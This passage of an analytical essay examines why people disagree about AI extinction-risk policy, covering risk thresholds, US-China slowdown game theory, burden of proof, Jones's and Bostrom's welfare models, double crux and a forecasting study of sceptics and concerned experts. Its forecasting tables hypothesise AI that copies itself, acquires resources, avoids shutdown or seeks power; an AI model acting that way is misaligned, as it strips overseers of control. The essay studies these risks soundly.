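| **Short timeline** | Amodei: a law that limits how fast AI improves | Huang (nearest match): no such law, and companies run as fast as they can |
| **Long timeline** | Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (nearest match): develop AI slowly until the risk is negligible | Narayanan and Kapoor: build resilience and avoid drastic intervention |

Amodei's place is the most secure, although the 10–25% figure is second-hand. Huang's zero covers only the years to 2030, so he could believe either that powerful AI is harmless or that it will arrive later. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that delay might deprive humanity of some of the benefits of AI, but extinction would deprive it of all of them. That argument would still apply on a long timeline, but it doesn't show that they expect one. Narayanan and Kapoor clearly expect slow change, but they did not try to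 quantify probabilities in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, so their place in the low-risk column is an inference from their confidence that people can keep control of AI.

Even people in the same cell can want different policies. An expert writing for Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thought extinction could be more likely than not and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Amodei rejects stopping development. Going from 25% to just over 50% only doubles the probability, which would rarely be enough to turn support for pacing into support for a ban. They probably disagree more about what would be lost under a ban and whether it could work.

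Rinehart fits neither column. He doubts that fast progress implies a high risk, but he also writes that if advanced AI reduces mortality, "we should be willing to bear even large existential risks". He might therefore support the same policy even if he came to think the risk was high. This fits the formula, because C, the loss from a slowdown, would include the people whom earlier AI could have saved. If that raised C from 1 to 10 in the first example, the threshold would be 50%, and even the person who estimates the risk at 20% would oppose the policy. In an earlier model, Jones likewise found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

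### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to any use of estimates of this risk in government. They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use past frequencies, but nothing in the past is enough like extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. The third way is personal judgment, which a forecaster can defend only with a good record on other questions.

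They argue that such a record could not reveal the errors that matter here. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other is better using a standard scoring rule, and about a trillion using another. So a record can't show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. This matters most when the threshold is very low. In the example where L is 10,000, the policy is worth adopting at 0.12% but not at 0.012%, and no track record could distinguish between those two estimates.

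Estimates also vary greatly among people who have thought hard about the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median specialist forecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even the lower figures are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study it. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt measures that would help even if the risk were negligible.

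In 2026 they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface in which they say that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They accept forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress, but they want policymakers to know that no validated method produced these numbers. Müller and Spielkamp raise two further objections in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of AI. They argue that a huge L can make even a speculative probability outweigh every present concern, and that the arithmetic leaves out rights, which in their view large benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh.

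The main reply is that a government has to decide on a policy even if it makes no estimate. If it accepts the inputs in the first example and rejects the policy because of its cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 5%. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay also asks how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Their claim about restriction is a claim about r, for which there is no better record of past cases than for p.

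Others defend the numbers more directly. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that assigning probabilities to such events can be useful for policy, partly because explicit forecasts show who has been right about AI progress. *We're all going to die?* agrees that percentages create an illusion of precision, but accepts them as statements of personal confidence and says that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves discussion. The economist Danial Lashkari, commenting on Jones's paper, acknowledged that its inputs are hugely uncertain but urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

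The reply shows that refusing to estimate the risk is not neutral. But we cannot infer a government's beliefs about the risk from its decision. The government may reject the policy because it expects the policy to fail, or because it thinks officials should not restrict people's freedom on grounds they cannot explain. Having to choose also does not make any estimate more accurate. The reader's comment weakens the case for confidently opposing restrictions, but it is not an argument for them.

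How much the unreliability of the estimates matters depends on the policy's threshold. If a policy has such large downsides that its threshold is 30%, the tournament's median estimates of 0.38% and 3% both fall far short, and nobody needs to know which is closer to the truth. If the threshold is 1%, the two medians support opposite decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the evidence can't show which to believe. Both medians exceed a threshold of 0.05%, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records is strongest there, because both could be too high by a large factor. Someone who adopts a policy because of such an error loses little if the policy's downsides are small, but could lose a great deal if they are large and the threshold is low only because L is enormous.

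The AI Futures Project's proposed cap would make a rule depend on one of these estimates. Assessors would have to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of, say, 0.3%, for an event that has never happened. They could get some practice by forecasting smaller disasters. Harford notes that we can observe losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives and may learn something from them about larger risks. Assessors who predicted those losses well would deserve more trust about similar accidents on a larger scale, but their record would be much weaker evidence that they could estimate the risk from a superintelligence that nobody can control.

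## Testing beliefs about rivals, the burden of proof and values

Suppose two people expect AI to be capable of causing a catastrophe within five years, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. One wants their government to slow AI development and the other does not. Their timelines and risk estimates match, so those cannot explain the disagreement. They may disagree about whether rival countries would slow down as well, who has to prove their case while the facts remain unclear, or what is worth risking and for whose sake.

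### Whether rivals would slow down too

The threshold formula treats r, the share of the risk that a policy removes, as a single number. For a slowdown, r depends on what other countries do. Suppose a slowdown would remove 0.3 of the risk if rivals joined, because everyone would gain time for safety work. If they did not join, it would increase the risk by 0.1, because a less careful developer might take the lead. If q is the probability that rivals join, the expected share removed is

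r = 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q) = 0.4q − 0.1

This is positive only if q exceeds 25%. Someone who puts q at 60% expects the slowdown to remove 14% of the risk, while someone who puts it at 15% expects it to add 4%. They could agree about everything else and still want opposite policies.

When q is 25%, the slowdown leaves the risk unchanged. To be worthwhile, it must reduce the risk enough to outweigh the losses it causes. If a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as those losses, a person who puts the risk at 20% needs r to exceed 5%, which requires q to exceed 37.5%. A person who puts the risk at 5% needs q to exceed 75%.

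People who agree on q, the chance that rivals join a slowdown, can still disagree about its effects. If a slowdown removes a share g of the risk when rivals join and adds a share h when they don't, it reduces the risk only if q > h/(g + h). Someone who thinks a lone slowdown is harmless sets h at zero, so the rivals' choice affects only how much the slowdown helps. Someone who sets g at 0.3 and h at 0.6 needs q to exceed 67%. Part of that 0.6 may depend on a value premise, since people disagree about whether a world dominated by a rival government's AI would itself be a catastrophe.

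The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies internet policy, argues that two incompatible stories have driven AI policy for four years. The first is that AI might escape human control and destroy us, so countries should slow down together. The second is that America is racing China, so it should speed up alone. The group sees both stories in what the American government did in June 2026. In an executive order, the government praised the country's refusal to burden the industry with regulation, but also asked companies to give officials access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the ban at the end of the month.

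The group also accuses Anthropic of incoherence. In July, the company and 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Such an effort would need China, which Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips.

A person can consistently believe both stories, even though they recommend opposite policies. Someone who thinks that AI could be catastrophic and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous has a high g and a high h, so their policy depends on q. Chip controls can fit this view too, because if they slow China down, an American slowdown gives away less. That might lower h from 0.1 to 0.05 and the threshold from 25% to about 14%, and a person who puts q at 20% would then support the slowdown. But if the controls also made China less willing to cooperate, and q fell to 10%, that person would oppose it again. Anthropic's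 position is coherent if the controls lower h enough to make up for any fall in q, which is a causal premise that people can dispute.

Public statements tell us little about q. In September, Trump told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied to the calls for a slowdown that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. This sounds like a refusal, but he may have been objecting to Amodei's essay, which had also called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world. Guo did not say what China would do if offered a joint slowdown.

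Two weeks later, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side, and neither government promises to slow anything. In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can support.

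The hotline agreement should raise q only slightly. A government that meant to keep racing would still want a warning if another country's AI escaped control, so the two sides would be almost as likely to agree to a hotline even if neither would ever slow down. An agreement to let inspectors confirm that large data centers were idle would be much stronger evidence, because a government that meant to race would be unlikely to accept it.

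The probability also isn't fixed, because each side's expectations affect the other's choice. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the stories countries tell about AI lead to conflicting policies that hinder cooperation. If Washington refuses to slow down because it expects Beijing to race, Beijing has more reason to race. A country can also slow down conditionally and resume if the other side does not follow. If that cut h to 0.02, the threshold would fall to about 6%, and many people who disagree about China's intentions would no longer need to resolve that disagreement.

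One way to find out whether rivals are the crux is to ask supporters of the slowdown whether they would still want it if China refused to join, and opponents whether they would accept it if China joined and inspectors could confirm that it had. Huang has more or less said he wouldn't, since he said the country should go as fast as it can irrespective of anybody else. Trump often cites China, but he has also called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, so a Chinese slowdown might not win him over. Amodei wants American companies to start slowing down before any deal with China, which makes sense only if he thinks an early slowdown would give away little of the lead.

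People easily mistake disputes about rivals for disputes about who is ahead. They exchange figures on chips and model rankings, but nobody changes their policy, because the same gap can support either side. A large American lead might be a reason to slow down, because the country has time to do so, or a reason to keep going, because the lead is worth keeping. A small lead might make it reckless to slow down alone, or make an agreement urgent. If both sides accept the same estimate of the gap and still disagree, they should compare their values of q, g and h instead of comparing models.

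### Who has to prove their case

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that nobody knows what very capable AI will do. Many conclude that we should wait, but some of them want to delay regulating AI until somebody shows that it is dangerous, while others want to delay building it until somebody shows that it is safe. Each side treats its own policy as the default and asks the other for proof.

The economist Tyler Cowen took the first position in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He considered the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that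 we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so we may as well get the benefits of AI. He thought those benefits could be immense, that America should use its lead, and that international cooperation was not a real option. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax. He then tried to repair Cowen's argument in three ways and rejected each.

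The first repair starts from the record of past inventions. Perhaps a hundred major ones have appeared since farming began, and none has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander pointed out that one could equally count the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species arose from an older one. By his account, the newer species wiped out the older one every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Being uncertain gives us no reason to choose one comparison over the other.

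The second repair is to list a hundred possible futures and give each a 1% chance. Anybody can lower the estimated risk this way by thinking of more futures, and the listed futures may not be equally likely. The third is to assume that a danger is absent until somebody proves it. Alexander compared this to doctors early in the Covid pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anybody had studied whether it did.

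These replies answer the claim that uncertainty makes extinction improbable, but not the other half of Cowen's case, that standing still is impossible. Alexander left that argument out, so somebody could accept everything he wrote and still go ahead with AI because of it. But this half of the case depends on Cowen's forecasts that the good would considerably outweigh the bad and that AI could prolong American dominance. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, Cowen can't make those forecasts either.

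Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness. He wrote that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but the result depends on how the question is worded. "AI kills everyone or it doesn't" gives 50%, while "AI kills everyone, enslaves everyone or does neither" gives 33% by the same reasoning. This shows that no starting point is neutral. Alexander does not rely on the rule for AI, and he reached his own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction after long thought.

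In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner explained why evidence alone can't settle such a dispute. He argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

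A demand for proof implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let F be the harm from restricting AI when it was safe, and M the harm from failing to restrict it when it was dangerous. Restriction has the lower expected harm when the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M). A person who insists on 95% certainty of danger before restricting AI is therefore acting as if a needless restriction were 19 times as bad as a missed danger. A person who insists on 95% certainty of safety before building it is acting as if a missed danger were 19 times as bad as a needless restriction. If both put the probability of danger at 20%, the first will build and the second will not, because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

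Each side often defends its default by saying that the other side's mistake would be hard to undo. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* describes people such as Cowen and Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as worrying that early rules would commit society to predictions it can't trust, and that laws are hard to repeal. They would rather let courts, standards bodies and state governments respond to specific harms as they appear. People who favor precaution point out that nobody can respond to an extinction. A bad law can last for decades, but a legislature can repeal it, so irreversibility favors precaution when the danger is extinction. It favors precaution much less clearly when courts can compensate the harm.

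Some people would keep the burden of proof where it is even if both mistakes were equally harmful. In EconTalk's interview *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen argued that people who fear AI must make a more convincing case, and that they are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state for the sake of an uncertain risk. This is a value premise about what governments may do. Others hold the opposing value premise that a company may not expose the public to a deadly risk without first showing that the risk is small.

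The dispute continued in two 2025 papers on "evidence-based" AI policy. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should guide policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and protecting outside researchers who examine them in good faith. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warned that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They wrote that industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, so the first aim of AI regulation should be to find out what the risks are.

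The two papers therefore agree on much of what a government should do first. Neither policy of waiting produces that evidence by itself, because AI companies hold much of it and gain little by publishing what might count against them. Demanding proof of danger even gives a company a reason not to look for it. Requiring companies to test their models and report the results would inform both sides, but it would not settle what a government should do in the meantime. A United Nations panel of 40 experts called this timing problem a dilemma for policymakers in its first report, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026).

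A good way to find someone's default is to ask, "If we learned nothing more about this for five years, what should happen in the meantime?" One person will say that development should continue, another that it should stop at its present level, and neither can answer by calling for more research. When two people both say "there is no evidence" and each thinks this supports their own policy, they are arguing about the burden of proof. Another sign of this dispute is that someone keeps raising the standard of evidence as researchers publish new studies.

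### What is worth the risk

The value premises behind a policy are easier to see in a model because its author has to write them down. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asked how much danger to accept in exchange for wealth, before he turned to how much to spend on AI safety. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes people 10% richer every year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

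He estimated that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's, and the gain is 10%, so society should start running it. As people get richer, however, additional purchases matter less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

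How soon that happens depends again on θ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value (Jones calls it γ). If the annual risk of extinction is 1% and θ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a total risk of 33%. If θ = 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. But if the annual risk were 2%, the first year would bring a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so they should never switch the AI on at either value of θ. Two people could therefore disagree because of their values when the annual risk is 1%, but not when it is 2%.

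In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

The table shows this maximum acceptable risk for AI that raises growth to 10% a year, and for AI that immediately makes consumption infinite. In the columns for longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, so people live to 200 on average.

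| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At θ = 2, even infinite wealth would add little well-being, because on Jones's figures the average American already has six-sevenths of the most well-being that consumption could provide, and ordinary growth would supply some of the rest. Extra years of life don't lose value in this way. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because AI would be adding years of life as well as putting them at risk. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 10% and use θ = 2 would therefore make opposite choices if only one of them expected AI to extend life, and their disagreement would be about a forecast.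 If they shared the forecast but one used θ = 1.01 and the other θ = 2, they would disagree about values.

Jones notes two omissions from the model that could favor caution. It doesn't allow society to invest in safety or wait until the risk is lower. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left.

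### Whose welfare counts

Jones's second model counts everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, but gives less weight to later years. Lowering the discount rate gives those years more weight. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, this makes society more cautious, and the maximum acceptable risk for infinite consumption at θ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the maximum from 30.4% to 91.2%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives.

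The direction of the effect is more believable than the 91.2% figure, which is sensitive to the discount rates Jones assumes. After allowing for births and deaths, he discounts the future by 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. The first rate is eleven times the second, and that ratio accounts for nearly all of the result. If the discount rate were exactly zero before allowing for deaths, his formula would give about 52%.

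The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his early warnings about superintelligence, made a different choice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence which went well would cure aging and leave them with 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it immediately gives a longer average life than never building it when

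(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is that high mostly because success is assumed to give people 1,400 years. If success gave them only 60 years, compared with the 40 they would otherwise have, the threshold would be 33%.

Society could also wait while researchers make the AI safer, but in Bostrom's model about 2.5% of people die each year that it waits. His formula implies that society should launch the AI once the risk has fallen to a level that depends on how fast safety improves.

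| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately | 50% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1% |

A long wait makes sense only if progress is neither so slow that waiting is pointless nor so fast that a short wait is enough. In Bostrom's model, discounting later years tends to lengthen the wait, as does assuming that a person's thousandth year is worth less to them than their fiftieth. A better quality of life after success shortens it. In many versions of the model, the best course is to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn most about safety once they can study the real system. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries, and writes that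 his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Interests differ even among people alive today. In Bostrom's model, old, sick or poor people have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so they should want superintelligence sooner than young, comfortable people. A policymaker who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer an earlier date. Jones likewise finds that poor people should accept larger risks than rich people in exchange for higher living standards.

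Counting future people can reverse the conclusion. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, because he was counting everyone who might ever live. A delay of a few decades takes almost nothing from a future that could last millions of years, but it deprives most people alive today of their only chance of a much longer life. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept more. In that model, better safety techniques might not reduce the danger, since they could lead selfish developers to launch earlier.

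The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whom Haggstrom and many other living people care about. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This second objection would apply even if Bostrom had counted everyone's welfare correctly, because it concerns who may impose the risk. Similarly, a surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation on a whole city without the residents' consent, even if the average resident would live longer.

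In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the paper's conclusion follows almost trivially from its choice to ignore future people. Bostrom replied that he did not claim this choice was correct, and that it was worth working out what one part of a more complicated moral view implies. He added that governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally. His critic cited nuclear waste rules that look hundreds of years ahead. Both can be right, since a government can care less about future people than about present ones and still care whether there are any. A survey can measure how much voters care about humanity's future, but it can't settle how much weight a government should give it.

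The podcast study found that values were seldom the root of experts' disagreements about existential risk, so an analyst should not assume that values divide every pair of opponents. The analyst can check by fixing the facts and asking both people to choose: "Suppose we both knew that this AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise double our lifespans. Would you build it?" If the answers differ, the analyst can ask each person whose lives they counted and whether a majority would have to agree first.

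People often miss a dispute over values because both sides argue with numbers. One side cites the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and the other cites an estimate of the risk of extinction. If each side accepts the other's number but still supports the same policy, better numbers will not settle the dispute. They need to discuss how to weigh the deaths AI might prevent against the existing lives and future births it would put at risk.

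## Asking the disputants what would change their minds

An analyst can swap timelines, risk estimates and values between two written arguments without consulting the people who made them. But the result depends on how well the analyst has reconstructed each argument, and Amodei or Huang might reject a premise the analyst supplied for him. If both sides are willing to talk, the analyst can ask them what would change their minds.

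### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American nonprofit that teaches reasoning in workshops, developed a method for such conversations. Its aim is to find a double crux, a statement that the two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of the center's handbook, describes five steps:

1. Find a disagreement.
2. Define it precisely, preferably as a choice between actions.
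3. List each person's cruxes and look for one in common.
4. Imagine learning that the shared crux is true, and then that it is false, to check that it really would change both people's conclusions.
5. Repeat the process on the crux itself until it leads to something they can check.

Suppose a senator wants a law on testing AI models and an executive opposes it. They first agree that the law would give independent evaluators 30 days with each frontier model before its release. The senator supports it because she thinks companies' own tests miss dangerous behavior. The executive thinks those tests catch nearly all of it. So when each lists what would change their mind, both lists include the question of whether outsiders would find serious problems that companies had missed.

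They then imagine the answers. If evaluators examined the last ten models released and found nothing new, the senator would drop her bill. If they found serious problems in three of the ten, the executive expects he would support it, but then notices he would still worry about evaluators leaking his company's designs. This is a second crux for him, so they add a rule that evaluators work on the company's premises. Both now accept that the law is worth passing if and only if outsiders would find serious problems that companies miss, so they know which test to run even though they still disagree about the law.

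Sabien counts a discussion as a success if both people come to accept the same if-then statements, even if they never agree on the conclusion.

Sacks came close to offering a double crux in September, when he made his support for a slowdown depend on how frightening the unreleased models were. If outside evaluators found those models harmless, Amodei would lose much of his reason for slowing down. But Sacks supported only voluntary slowdowns, so he might not support a law even if the evaluators found the models frightening.

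There is little evidence on how well the method works. Sabien writes that it "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR has written that even inexpert attempts seem valuable, but this is the impression of people who teach the method. A reader of Sabien's chapter gives an example of how it can fail, in which people with no medical training compared their own beliefs to decide whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, when they needed a textbook. Two people arguing about AI could likewise compare their own beliefs about a crux that specialists have already investigated.

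Double crux also relies on candor. Sabien points out that someone who wants to win has a reason to hide their real crux among many lesser points. A chief executive arguing in public usually wants to win, so the method is better suited to private conversation.

Disputants can't rely on a chatbot to name the crux for them. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had language models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 other events several times each, and compared the forecasts to find the factual questions on which they differed. They also asked models to predict those questions in advance. The predicted and actual questions overlapped less than if they had been pooled and split at random. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one predicted question was about free throws, while one actual question was how many turnovers Iowa State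 had forced in an earlier game. The study tested disagreements among a model's own forecasts, so a model might do better or worse with two people's arguments.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The most thorough attempt to find cruxes about AI risk is an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree on questions or tests that bear on their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published it in 2025.

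The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. In the study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or any collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

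Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into forecasting questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030, and asked participants how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk.

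The median estimate among the concerned fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The two sides seem to have understood each other, since each gave a fair summary of the other's best arguments in a final survey. But each placed the burden of proof on the other. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned said that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

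The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and said that demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more.

### How much an answer would change one person's mind

To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called value of information, the amount by which a person expects an answer to reduce their uncertainty. Suppose someone gives an existential catastrophe a probability p. They think some earlier event has a probability q, and they would revise p to p₁ if it happened and to p₀ if it did not. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write the measure as

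Value of information = H(p) − [qH(p₁) + (1 − q)H(p₀)]

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when the person's probability is 50% and 0 when they are certain either way.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who starts at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, they would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it did not, they would raise it to 29.7%. As Bayes' rule requires, the weighted average of the two answers is the original estimate:

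0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

Their uncertainty starts at 0.811 bits. It would be 0.335 bits if the event happened and 0.878 if it did not, which averages 0.769 when weighted by the probability of each outcome. The value of information is the difference, 0.042 bits, or about 5% of the 0.811 bits they would gain by learning whether the catastrophe will occur. This was typical of a concerned participant's best question. The median sceptic's best question was worth about 10% of their maximum, but the sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

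The averaging rule also lets an interviewer catch mistakes. Suppose the same person said they would fall to 10% if the event happened and stay at 25% if it did not. The average would be 22%, not their current 25%, so the answers are inconsistent. If they are sure of the 10%, the other figure has to be 28.75%. The researchers asked participants only for their estimate if an event happened, then used this rule to calculate their estimate if it did not.

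The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows need not average out in this way.

| Event by 2030 | Probability: concerned / sceptics | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
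| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy its own AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
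| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Some popular topics, such as compulsory testing and faster American economic growth, had no value of information for the median person on either side. Learning about them would not change that person's estimate of the risk, though they might still matter for policy.

For each group, the most informative question that would have an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. That reasoning makes sense for a forecaster but helps an analyst little, because the analyst would still have to find out what evidence could persuade those people.

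An event's value of information also depends on how likely the event is. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1.3%, more than ten times as high as before. But sceptics gave this a probability of only about 0.25%, so it has almost no value of information for them. That makes it a poor choice of question to investigate, but it is still worth watching for, because such a large change in sceptics' estimates would be a reason to reopen the dispute.

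### Whether an answer would bring two people together

An answer can tell both people a great deal and still leave them just as far apart. The researchers therefore used a second measure, value of discrimination, which is the amount by which an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their estimates are a and b, the disagreement is

D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]

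This adds up what each person would gain, on a standard scoring rule for forecasts, by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. The value of discrimination is then

D now − [c × D if the event happens + (1 − c) × D if it does not]

where c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event, calculated as the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative result means they should expect to disagree more.

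A good double crux scores very high. In the study's invented example, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an economic transformation by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely that transformation is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove more than 99% of their disagreement.

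The researchers found no question like that. The best by this measure was the first in the table, whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, the figures were:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
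| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
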